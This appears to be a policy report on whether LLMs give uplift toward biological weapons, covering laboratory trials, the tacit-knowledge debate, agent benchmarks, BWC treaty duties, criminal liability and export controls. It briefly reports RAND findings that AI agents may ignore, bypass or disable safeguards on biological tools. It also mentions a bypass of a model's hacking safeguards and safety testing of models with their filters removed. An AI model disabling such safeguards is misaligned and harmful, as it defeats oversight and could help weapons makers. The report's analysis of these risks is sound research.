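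A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that the fourfold ratio reflects accuracies of 5 per cent without LLMs and 17 per cent with them. This is a fair objection to the headline, because a low starting point makes a ratio look more impressive, and the assisted novices still got most answers wrong. But the gain is large by the standards of this field, and a person who can check an answer by trying it does not need to be right the first time.

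### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of whether such help works in a real laboratory. The researchers' organisation, the non-profit Active Site, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked on five tasks that model how a scientist makes a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how.

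The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, not even the AI summaries in search results. The other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The difference is too small to support a conclusion, since two more successes in the LLM group would have reversed it.

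The LLM group usually did better on smaller measures. In the cell task, 68.8 per cent of the LLM group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The LLM group also succeeded in that task about six days sooner, and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After pooling the results of all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that LLM access multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 per cent credible interval, which has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value under their statistical model, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 0.74 would mean that LLMs made people less successful. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main measure, which they had registered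 in advance.

The figure of 1.4 refers to one task. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of three independent stages, the overall chance would rise by a factor of about 2.7. Hong and colleagues estimated a smaller effect for the three core tasks together, a factor of 1.32 with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The upper ends of these intervals still matter for planning against bad outcomes.

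The trial did not prove that AI was useless either. The researchers designed it assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the LLM group would complete the core tasks. So few people did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is still evidence against the idea that chatbots in 2025 could turn most novices into competent virologists within two months.

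A real attacker would face harder conditions than the participants did in some ways and easier ones in others. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to join the tasks into one continuous project. But they could work only during four-hour sessions, could not ask another person for help, and had only eight weeks, while a determined attacker might have years.

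### What the transcripts revealed

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis of the trial's records, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans). It concentrated on the DNA task, the only one in which the LLM group had fewer successes than the internet group. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to make some choices that required only a computer. The original analysis suggested that 56 of the 77 people in the LLM group had chosen correctly, but only 12 completed the task, so a lack of practical skill looked like the main obstacle.

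According to their notebooks, many participants had requested several materials, some right and some wrong, and had then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that only 29 of the 56 had reached the hands-on work with choices that could have succeeded. The 12 successes therefore represent 41 per cent of those with a real chance, rather than 21 per cent of all participants. The models had often given incorrect advice, and Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times that LLMs would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

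This matters for forecasting because developers can correct bad advice more easily than they can give a user practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes and answered badly worded questions better. They infer that a new trial could find greater uplift. The inference is reasonable, but 17 of the 29 people who made workable choices still failed, and those who chose well may also have been more capable. Putting old questions to a new model also doesn't show what a novice would do with the better answers.

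Only another trial could settle that, and as of October 2026 nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Rodriguez and colleagues described such studies as still to be done. Such trials are slow to produce results. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026, after developers had released newer models.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

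Tacit knowledge is skill that is hard to write down or teach, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Sceptics of AI uplift often treat it as the main barrier to a biological weapon, since a chatbot can supply instructions but not experience. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), a leading statement of this case, the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued from past programmes that even well-funded teams struggled because know-how is held by groups of people who work together and is hard to pass on to others. Aum Shinrikyo's failed biological weapons programme fits her account.

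*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak, replied in October 2026 that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn to measure liquids accurately or keep a sample sterile within weeks, but learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes may take years. They note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and that school pupils and amateurs also learn laboratory techniques. In their view, the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills, so an attacker's inexperience offers little protection.

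The distinction is useful, but the argument depends on that last claim, which outsiders cannot check because publishing the evidence would be dangerous. The experiments provide some support for each side. Before the Active Site trial, the researchers expected the cell task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the participants without AI succeeded. Anthropic was similarly surprised in 2024, when all eight people in a pilot did well, though the procedures were fairly basic. Those with Claude did no better than the others. However, about 94 per cent of the participants in the Active Site trial failed to complete the core tasks, even in a fully equipped laboratory.

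Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, and participants who used LLMs more heavily did not do better at the cell task. Watching someone perform a technique evidently conveys things that text does not. Novices can therefore learn some of this supposedly tacit knowledge from videos, without a mentor, but this does not count as uplift because they do not need AI to do it.

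### Experts and AI agents

Some critics think novices are the wrong people to study. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for experts matters more and will come first. Arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose a trained biologist has chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 at the three stages of the earlier example, or 27 per cent overall. Multiplying the last chance by 1.4 raises the total to about 38 per cent, a gain of almost 11 percentage points, while the same factor gives the novice less than a quarter of one point. But there are far fewer experts than novices, and most would be risking their careers. Which group adds more to the danger depends on how many people in each would try, which laboratory experiments cannot measure.

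The evidence on experts is thinner and comes mostly from ordinary science. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, the records of real drug discovery and genomics projects and asked them to decide what to do next. The best two, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 per cent of the criteria drawn from the laboratory's own decisions. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The test had only 20 tasks, each agent tried them once, and the scoring treated the laboratory's decision as correct, although another choice might have worked. Even so, choosing the next experiment is close to what Jia and colleagues call expert judgement, and the models were still weak at it in September 2026.

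Agents do better at analysing data. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* describes a test in which Anthropic gave Claude real datasets and the software to study them. Claude Mythos Preview solved 82.6 per cent of the 76 problems that at least one human expert had solved, but only about 30 per cent of the 23 that no expert had solved. On the harder problems it usually succeeded in only one or two of five attempts. An expert who can recognise a correct answer may find even an unreliable assistant useful, but a novice might follow a wrong answer.

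The most important change for both novices and experts may be that AI agents can now operate biological AI tools. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an association of leading AI companies, warns that this could lower the barrier to entry for novices and increase the maximum harm experts could cause. The brief cites a RAND study from June 2026 as evidence that agents can already select and operate several such tools at a basic level. It also cites RAND experiments suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable the tools' built-in safeguards.

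SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that models outperformed human experts when the work was well documented and consisted mainly of writing code, but came closer to the experts' level when it called for biological creativity. Tests like these can show that an agent completes a stage on a computer, but not whether the resulting design works, which can only be determined in a laboratory, or whether the user could have done the same work without the agent.

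OpenAI has begun to test longer sequences of work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's account of a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and run several weeks of experiments on harmless organisms, operating the instruments and recovering from mistakes. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no threshold yet for a worrying result. Setting one will be hard because the simulation assumed an advanced and well-resourced facility, which a state might have but a lone novice would not.

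In another exercise, OpenAI asked two experts in pandemic science to get ideas for new biological threats from the model without its usual safeguards. They judged it weak at combining known concepts into anything new. The experts used simple prompts to imitate an adversary without specialised knowledge, so their judgement is little evidence of what a state's scientists could get from the same model over months of work.

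## Whether an AI developer can unlawfully assist a weapons programme

The BWC binds governments, so a company cannot breach it. But if an AI developer helped a weapons programme, its government might have breached the BWC by taking part or by allowing the help, and the company might have committed a crime under national law. Whether the government breached the BWC depends mainly on what it did to prevent the help, while the company's criminal liability depends mainly on what it knew or intended.

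### Who may not receive help

Under Article III, a state party may not transfer the agents, toxins, weapons, equipment and means of delivery banned by Article I "to any recipient whatsoever, directly or indirectly". This ban covers only those items. A state party also may not "in any way" assist, encourage or induce "any state, group of states or international organizations" to make or acquire them. Help "in any way" must include advice and software, but the list of recipients omits companies, terrorist groups and individuals.

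Article III does not fit AI well. Giving someone access to a chatbot is not a transfer, because neither the model nor its answers are among the banned items, but it could easily be assistance. The article bans assistance only to states and international organizations. On the wording alone, a government that gave a model to another state's weapons programme would therefore breach Article III, but a government that gave the same model to a terrorist group would not.

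Few governments would defend that result. The BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* (1996) affirmed that Article III is "sufficiently comprehensive to cover any recipient whatsoever", including recipients below the level of the state, and the 2011 conference repeated this. The UN's disarmament office goes further on its page *Biological Weapons Convention*, summarising the article as a ban on assisting "anyone".

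The declarations do not quite support that summary. The treaty uses "recipient" for someone who receives a transfer, and the 1996 conference discussed how to stop individuals and subnational groups from acquiring agents and toxins "through transfers". A draft declaration, apparently from the 2001 BWC Review Conference, also tied the phrase to transfers, though that conference adopted no declaration. States have clearly agreed that nobody may hand a pathogen to a terrorist, but whether they have agreed that Article III forbids giving a terrorist advice is open to argument.

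States parties last adopted agreed views on the articles in 2016, in a declaration that Duncan (2017), then a British foreign office minister, described to Parliament. They added none at the 2022 conference.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) fills much of this gap. It requires states to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to get biological weapons, and to apply those laws to anyone who would "participate in them as an accomplice, assist or finance them". The laws must therefore cover an AI company that helps a cult get such weapons, as well as the cult itself.

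States must also control "related materials", which include technology only if a relevant treaty, multilateral arrangement or national control list already covers it. A government need not control an unlisted model, but it must still criminalise using one to help terrorists. The resolution also calls on governments to tell industry about its obligations under these laws, though this wording is weaker than that of the binding paragraphs.

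### What Article IV requires

Under Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention, each state party must take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent five acts involving the items banned by Article I: developing, making, storing, acquiring and keeping them. A state prohibits these acts by passing a law, but preventing them also requires measures such as enforcing that law and securing laboratories.

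The article's list of acts does not include assistance, and the article applies only within a state's territory, or under its jurisdiction or control elsewhere. Both limits matter if a Californian company's AI model helps a group on another continent to develop a weapon, because the group is outside American territory and the company, though inside it, is not developing a weapon.

Review Conferences have narrowed this gap without closing it. In 1996 they linked Article IV to terrorist and criminal use, and invited states to apply their laws to citizens abroad. By 2011 they were calling on states, where their constitutions allow, to apply penal laws abroad to "natural or legal persons", which includes companies. These laws would still concern the acts listed in Article IV. The 2011 declaration only noted the value of preventing "anyone" from transferring agents or equipment for hostile purposes.

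### The argument that allowing a release breaches the treaty

Suppose a government lets a company release a model that gives real help to people making biological weapons. The argument that the government has breached the BWC has four premises:

1. The BWC binds the government.
2. It requires the government to prevent weapons work by private persons.
3. The government could foresee that the model would help weapons makers.
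4. The government took no adequate measure to prevent this.

The treaty binds states, but that does not make the company's conduct the government's own. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, complains that AI companies do not answer to such regimes, which is why the argument has to show that a government is responsible for what the company does. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state is responsible for a private company's conduct if the company exercises governmental authority, if it acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state adopts the conduct as its own. A business licence or an ordinary purchase contract is not enough.

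A government that merely allows a release is therefore unlikely to have "assisted" anyone under Article III, so any argument that it broke the treaty has to rest on Article IV. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, made a similar distinction in 2007 in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. It held that complicity requires some positive action, whereas a state can breach a duty to prevent by doing nothing.

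Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires states to prevent private conduct that the convention bans, and the 2007 judgment helps to show how such a duty works. The court found that Serbia had not committed the genocide at Srebrenica, because it did not control the forces responsible, but had failed in its duty to prevent it. A state meets such a duty if it uses the means reasonably available to it, even if it does not succeed, and a state with more influence over events must do more. The court cautioned that it was interpreting the Genocide Convention, not every treaty with a duty to prevent.

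The duty to prevent genocide also has no territorial limit, whereas Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention does. The premise is sound when the weapons makers are in the government's own country. When they are abroad, the government's firmer obligation is to outlaw assistance under Resolution 1540, and it can meet that obligation by having and enforcing a suitable law.

A further difficulty is that, under the 2001 articles, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. The release alone would not breach that duty if nobody ever used the model to begin developing a weapon. But a government without any law against biological weapons would already be breaching its separate duty to prohibit them.

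**The help is foreseeable.** In 2007 the ICJ's test was whether the state knew, or should normally have known, of a serious risk. Governments have had warnings. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argued that existing models already posed the danger. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* cites a 2026 industry report that several developers had added restrictions because they could not rule out their models helping novices make chemical or biological weapons.

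But a company that cannot rule out a risk has not shown that the risk is serious, and the largest laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices from 2025 models. Foreseeability is much easier to establish for a particular model that did badly in its own safety tests than for chatbots in general. The Bulletin adds that companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments do. A government could therefore plead ignorance, but not very convincingly if it had never asked to see the test results.

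**No adequate measure was taken.** The legal standard is due diligence, meaning the care a responsible government would take in the circumstances. In a 2011 advisory opinion, judges of the Law of the Sea tribunal applied it to states that sponsor private companies to mine the seabed. They said that riskier activities call for greater care, and that measures adequate at one time may become inadequate as knowledge advances. On that reasoning, an ordinary criminal statute against biological weapons may have been enough in 1990 but may no longer be enough once software can supply some of the expertise.

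No Review Conference has specified what Article IV requires for AI, so it is unclear what a government must do to comply. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes European Union rules that require developers of general-purpose models posing systemic risk to evaluate them, test them against hostile users and report incidents. A government that enforced such rules could mount a good defence even if a weapons maker later misused a model. Its defence would be weaker if it relied entirely on companies' promises. This is the least certain of the four premises because states have left themselves so much discretion over how to meet the obligation.

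A further objection is that the same reasoning would condemn scientific publishing. Journals print methods that a hostile reader could use, and governments know it. In 2012, after months of dispute, two journals published experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu transmissible between ferrets. If a government must stop every foreseeable contribution to a weapon, it should arguably have suppressed those papers and many ordinary ones in microbiology. States parties have firmly rejected anything like that, insisting in their 1996 and 2011 declarations that governments should not use Article III to restrict transfers of scientific knowledge for peaceful purposes.

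The objection shows that foreseeable help to someone cannot be enough for a breach, but the argument still applies to a model that creates a serious and specific risk. Unlike a published paper, a model can answer follow-up questions and suggest why an experiment failed. A company that hosts its model can also block a few dangerous uses and leave the rest available, so a government can ask for precautions without suppressing a field of research. Open-weight release is closer to publication because the developer gives up that control.

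Even a sound argument would have no court to decide it, because the BWC has no clause that sends disputes to the ICJ. Its members do accuse one another of violations. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recounts American allegations against Russia and North Korea, and Russian allegations about laboratories in Ukraine. Those allegations concern work that governments were said to have run or supported. An accusation about a private company's software would go through the same weak procedures, so the argument is more useful to legislators deciding what their country must do under Article IV than to anyone hoping to have a government condemned.

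### What the company must know or intend

Two American statutes are the most relevant. Section 175 of Title 18 of the US Code, the main offence in the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, carries a sentence of up to life in prison. It applies to anyone who knowingly develops or holds an agent or toxin "for use as a weapon", or knowingly assists a foreign state or any organisation to do so. Congress defined use as a weapon to include any purpose other than protection, genuine research or other peaceful ends. Prosecutors need not prove that anyone planned a particular attack, but they must prove that a company accused of assisting knew it was helping with such work.

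In American criminal law, the term "organisation" does not include a lone individual. To charge a company with helping an individual, prosecutors would have to use either the general law on aiding and abetting, which applies only if the company intended to help the crime succeed, or a separate law on material support for terrorism. The material support law covers expert advice, and applies if the company knew or intended that its help would contribute to a breach of section 175.

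Section 842(p), which Congress passed in 1999, deals with information. It forbids teaching or distributing information about making or using a weapon of mass destruction, a term that includes biological weapons, in two situations:

- the person who provides the information intends someone to use it for a federal crime of violence
- the person who provides it knows that the particular recipient intends to use it for such a crime

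If the company itself has the criminal intention, its assistance can be unlawful even if it does not know who the recipient is. Otherwise, its assistance is unlawful only if it knows what the recipient is planning.

In Britain, the Biological Weapons Act 1974 closely follows Article I and also carries a maximum sentence of life. A 2001 amendment made it a crime to transfer an agent or toxin that is likely to serve a hostile purpose, if the person transferring it "knows or has reason to believe" this. That is a lower standard than in either American statute, because a supplier who carelessly ignored obvious warnings could be guilty. But this offence covers only agents and toxins, so it does not apply to a company that supplies answers or model weights. Prosecutors would have to treat the company as an accomplice, and English law generally requires an accomplice to have intended to assist or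 encourage the crime. The 2001 legislation also made it an offence for a British company to aid a foreigner's biological weapons work abroad.

Another British law, section 54 of the Terrorism Act 2000, comes closer to covering a chatbot. It forbids instruction in making biological weapons, including instruction made available to the public, and prosecutors do not initially have to prove a terrorist purpose. The accused has a defence if their purpose was wholly unconnected with terrorism. An AI company selling a general assistant could readily offer evidence of that, and prosecutors would then have to disprove the defence.

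Releasing a general-purpose model in the ordinary way probably does not amount to any of these offences. The company knows that a few of its millions of users may have terrible intentions, but it does not know which ones and does not want them to succeed. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack sued social media companies for aiding the group. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, although the companies knew in general that the group used their services. The case was civil, and an AI company is less passive than a platform because its model generates the answer. Still, a court is unlikely to uphold a prison sentence based on general knowledge that would not justify damages.

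American courts treat someone as knowing a fact if they believed it highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it, so companies cannot protect themselves from liability by refusing to investigate. A developer that switched off its monitoring because staff expected to find a weapons project would face much greater legal risk than one whose monitoring failed to detect the project.

### Three cases

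If an anonymous user asks a public chatbot for help with a dangerous procedure, gives no reason, and gets a useful answer because the model's safeguards fail, the user may be committing a crime. The company almost certainly is not, because it did not know who the user was or what they intended, and it had tried to prevent such answers.

If a user announces a plan to kill people, the legal question becomes whether the developer knows of it. The law does not recognise a model's knowledge, and courts have yet to decide whether a company "knows" something that only its software has processed. If an employee reads the conversation and leaves the account open, the company is much closer to the second situation in section 842(p), where the provider knows the recipient's plan. Safety monitoring can therefore give a company the knowledge that makes a later failure to act criminal, though deliberately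 avoiding that knowledge would be worse.

One wrong answer from an AI model would hardly show that the government had failed to exercise due diligence. Governments did not generally treat Aum Shinrikyo's attempts to make biological weapons as a Japanese breach of the BWC, and a single failure by a regulated company is a weaker case for a breach.

**A company knowingly serves a military laboratory.** A company can know that its customer is military without knowing that it makes weapons. Armies lawfully develop vaccines and detectors, and a contract for that work would not breach the treaty or the criminal law, although it may require an export licence. The company should still find out what the laboratory does, because a customer's refusal to explain an unusual request is a reason for suspicion.

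If the company knows that a foreign laboratory is developing biological weapons and continues to help, it falls within section 175. This is true even if the company supplied only software, because the section does not limit the form of assistance. A British company would fall under the 2001 offence of aiding weapons work abroad.

The company's own government would breach Article III if it had directed the company to help, because the company's conduct would then count as the government's. If the government had only knowingly ignored the help, its liability would be less clear. Resolution 1540 is mainly about non-state actors, and lawyers could dispute whether the duty it imposes to outlaw assistance covers help for another state's programme. If the laboratory belonged to the company's own government, that government would be breaching Article I directly, and an official order would not make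 the work lawful under the treaty for a contractor that knew its purpose.

**A company publishes open weights after its own tests showed serious uplift.** *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) describes a similar scenario. A company finds in testing that its model can develop new biological weapons and explain how to make them. Its engineers add safeguards, and the company still plans to release the weights, arguing that existing defences, such as checks on people who order dangerous materials, should be enough.

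Releasing the weights would be far more reckless than giving one bad answer. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that nobody can recall a released model, even after users have removed its safeguards. Yet the criminal law might not apply, because section 175 and section 842(p) require knowledge or intention, not just recklessness. The company knows that its model is dangerous, but it does not know that any particular person will use it to make a weapon, and it does not intend anyone to do so. Unless an employee had a hostile purpose, or knew that a weapons group was waiting for the download, a prosecution would probably fail. Victims might sue for negligence, and the company might have broken a frontier AI law, but neither is the same as being liable for helping to make a weapon.

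The case against the government is stronger here than in the example of the anonymous user. If officials had seen the test results, had the legal power to delay the release and did nothing, they would have known of a serious risk and ignored an obvious way to reduce it. If someone in the country then used the model to develop a weapon, all four premises of the argument would hold. If the weapons makers were abroad, the government could cite the territorial limit in Article IV in its defence, even though the weights had crossed the border in seconds.

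## Export controls on equipment, knowledge and AI models

Governments carry out Article III's ban on transfers mainly through export controls, which require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods or information abroad. In 2025 and 2026 the United States tried in several ways to extend these controls to AI.

### How governments decide on exports

The Australia Group keeps five common lists, two of which deal with chemical weapons. The other three cover human and animal pathogens and toxins, plant pathogens, and biological equipment such as large fermenters, spray dryers and machines that make DNA. Each member writes the lists into its own law, and companies apply to their own government for a licence to export a listed item.

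Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), officials consider the buyer's record, the stated use, any middlemen, and whether the recipient country has effective export controls. They refuse an export licence if they judge that the buyer intends the item for a weapons programme or terrorism, or that there is a significant risk of diversion.

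A catch-all rule covers goods that are not on any control list. An ordinary pump, for example, needs a licence if the government tells the exporter that the buyer may want it for biological weapons work. If the exporter already knows of such a purpose, it must inform the government, which then decides whether to require a licence.

Members also try not to approve exports that another member has refused. Suppose one country refuses to let a company sell a listed fermenter to a foreign institute, which then approaches a supplier in a second country. Under the group's "no undercut" policy, the second government must consult the first before it approves essentially the same sale to the same buyer. It may still approve the sale.

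Adding an item to the lists requires consensus. Brockmann (2025), in *The Australia Group at 40*, explains that governments find it hard to write a technical definition for a technology that is still changing, and that they worry about losing trade and scientific cooperation. Many members therefore prefer to rely on the catch-all rule and on talking to industry. This is sensible for new technology, but the catch-all works only when somebody already suspects the buyer. Members would rely mainly on this rule for AI, yet they coordinate on it least because the no-undercut policy does not apply to refusals made under it.

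### What counts as technology or software

Brockmann notes that concern has shifted from manufactured goods towards know-how, which often spreads through scientific cooperation. Specialists call the export of knowledge an intangible technology transfer. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2022) defines "technology" as specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. It can be technical data, such as plans, formulae and manuals, or technical assistance, such as training and advice. The controls apply only if the information is directly associated with a listed pathogen, toxin or piece of equipment. Explaining by telephone how to operate a listed fermenter can therefore require a licence, as exporting the fermenter does.

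Export controls on knowledge exempt information in the public domain, meaning anything that people may pass on without restriction. They also exempt basic scientific research, which aims mainly to understand fundamental principles rather than to achieve something practical, and the minimum information needed for a patent application. These exemptions protect publishing and teaching, and controlling papers that are already widely available would achieve little. But a scientist discussing a published method may still need a licence to share unpublished details about a listed pathogen.

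The rules on software are narrower and apply only where a list entry mentions software. The 2022 equipment list has one such entry, which covers software designed for the listed DNA machines that can design and build working genetic elements from sequence data. Software is exempt if it is in the public domain, or if it is on unrestricted public sale and buyers can install it without much help.

### Whether an AI model fits

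A general-purpose model does not fit these definitions well. Its weights are not specific information about a listed item, and nobody needs them to grow a listed bacterium or run a listed machine. They may not be software either, because the list defines software as programs, meaning sequences of instructions, and weights are numbers.

Some biological AI tools come closer to being controlled. A model that designs genomes does part of what the software entry describes, but the entry covers only software designed for the listed machines. The entry would apply if a manufacturer built such a model into the software that controls its DNA synthesiser. A model trained on unpublished experiments with one listed virus might count as technology directly associated with that virus. But the developers of many biological AI tools publish them, which puts them in the public domain.

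The Australia Group (2026) reported after its June meeting that members had updated the lists and discussed the benefits and risks of AI. It did not announce any controls on AI models.

Whether a developer is exporting anything also depends on what it does with the model. Sending the weights to a laboratory abroad is the simplest case, because the file crosses a border and the recipient can use it without the developer's involvement. If the weights met the definition of a listed item, the transfer would need a licence.

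When a foreign customer uses a model over the internet, the weights stay on the developer's servers. The group's definition of an export requires an actual shipment or transmission out of the country, so remote access alone does not seem to count as an export. Brockmann reports that countries differ in how they apply export controls to software and technology stored or shared through cloud computing. The group publishes no guidance on the question.

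When a model answers a user abroad, the developer transmits the text, so useful instructions for producing a listed toxin could be technical assistance. Much of the answer would probably come from public sources and so be exempt. But advice on why a particular experiment failed may never have been public, and the list does not specify whether new advice assembled from public facts is in the public domain. The developer could hardly apply for a licence before each answer, so in practice it would have to block the whole category of question or find out who was asking.

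### American controls since January 2025

On 13 January 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs most American export controls, issued the first control on advanced model weights. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), the control applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that BIS believed no existing model had reached. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination, and BIS would normally have refused licences for countries outside a favoured list.

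The rule did not cover published weights. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computation than the published model that used the most. This made some sense, since there is little point in withholding a model when a stronger one is free to download. But training computation is a poor measure of biological danger. Biological AI tools need far less of it than the largest general-purpose models, so they would have fallen below the threshold even if their developers had kept the weights private.

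BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. It formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026, as part of new controls on computer chips.

Three days after the rule on weights, BIS published *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (BIS, 2025). It covers advanced flow cytometers, which measure many characteristics of single cells at once, and mass spectrometers specially designed to study whole proteins. BIS explained that these machines produce large, high-quality datasets that countries of concern could use to train AI for military purposes, including human performance enhancement, brain-machine interfaces, new materials "and possibly biological weapons". Exporters need a licence for all but a group of favoured countries, and BIS refuses applications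 for China by default. Authorised medical devices are exempt. BIS expected to handle about 1,170 more licences a year.

This control works at an earlier stage than a control on weights, because a country that cannot get the instruments will find it harder to produce the data. It does not restrict the data themselves or the instruments that foreign laboratories already own. A Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 limits bulk transfers of Americans' genetic and similar data to China and five other countries, but it is meant to protect information about people and excludes data on pathogens.

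The Commerce Department went much further on 12 June 2026, when it sent Anthropic a letter about two of its newest models, Mythos and Fable. The company would need a licence to make them available to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the order followed a warning about a way to bypass the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities, so biology was not the reason. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

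A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos, and Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that the government published nothing about the episode in the Federal Register, its official journal of rules.

The department treated giving someone access to a model as an export, a legal position that Mondaq calls novel. If that position survives a challenge, the government could use the same kind of letter for a model with dangerous biological abilities. A private letter to one company can take effect at once, which is useful in an emergency, but it gives other developers no general standard to follow and the public no reasons to examine.

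In November 2026, BIS extended its controls to cover remote access to advanced chips. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the requirement can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre later starts serving such customers.

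The rule may be open to challenge. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, since the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The rule concerns the computing power used to train and run models. It could slow the development of a foreign model, but it does not control a finished model's output.

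### The dispute over Article X

Countries that import biological equipment have objected to these controls for decades, citing the promise of peaceful exchange in Article X of the BWC. Shearer, Vahey and colleagues (2025), in *BWC Article X*, trace the first draft of this promise to a 1971 Soviet-bloc text that largely followed the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. The promise attracted little opposition at the time and gave states that had never wanted biological weapons a reason to join the convention.

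The argument became bitter during the negotiations on a verification protocol in the 1990s. Some states, including China, proposed ending all restrictions on transfers between states parties. Others wanted a body that could rule on refused licences. Both proposals failed when the negotiations collapsed in 2001. Iran, Cuba and Venezuela have since been the most vocal critics, arguing that refusals and sanctions keep out medical supplies and so violate Article X. Exporting states reply that they do not block legitimate trade, and that Article III obliges them to refuse a sale that might contribute to a weapon.

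The exporting countries are right that Article X cannot override Article III. Article X covers exchange for peaceful purposes, and a government that supplied a suspected weapons programme could not excuse itself by citing cooperation. The exporting countries also have a practical reason to oppose an appeals body, since they would have to show it the intelligence behind each refusal, and the suspected country might have a seat on it.

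But Article III justifies only refusals meant to prevent the spread of biological weapons. The Australia Group's guidelines also let governments restrict exports "for other reasons of public policy", and general sanctions often have nothing to do with biological weapons. The American control on laboratory instruments is a mixed case, since BIS gave several military reasons for it and mentioned biological weapons only as a possibility. A country refused a mass spectrometer on those grounds could fairly complain that the BWC did not require the refusal.

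The complaint has wide support outside the exporting countries. In 2021, 2022 and 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted resolutions proposed by China on peaceful uses of technology. According to Brockmann, no member of the Australia Group voted for any of them. Kazakhstan, then the only non-member to have formally adopted the group's rules, voted for all three. Exporting states could answer their critics better if they documented the cooperation they provide. Since 2011, the BWC's members have encouraged one another to report on this cooperation every two years, but Shearer and colleagues found reports from only 12 members.

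When the BWC's Working Group met in August 2026, its chair first asked Australia, Cuba and the Netherlands to look for wording on transfer controls. He left the related issue of sanctions to separate talks led by India and Norway. Delegates disagreed about whether the text should mention Article X by name, and about how burdensome a proposal for voluntary reporting would be. CBW Events reported that one facilitator saw only "a very slim and a very narrow landing zone".

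On the last day of the session, delegates provisionally agreed a paragraph on "restrictions and/or limitations" on transfers, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). They had redrafted it to recall what earlier Review Conferences had accepted. They also agreed one of the paragraph's two sub-paragraphs and left the other for December. The compromise was possible because it relied on old wording, so it did little to settle who is right about refused licences.

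### Controlling information that copies at no cost

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief copies them, a licence requirement restrains only people willing to obey the law. Critics can therefore argue that controls designed for goods are bound to fail when governments apply them to AI.

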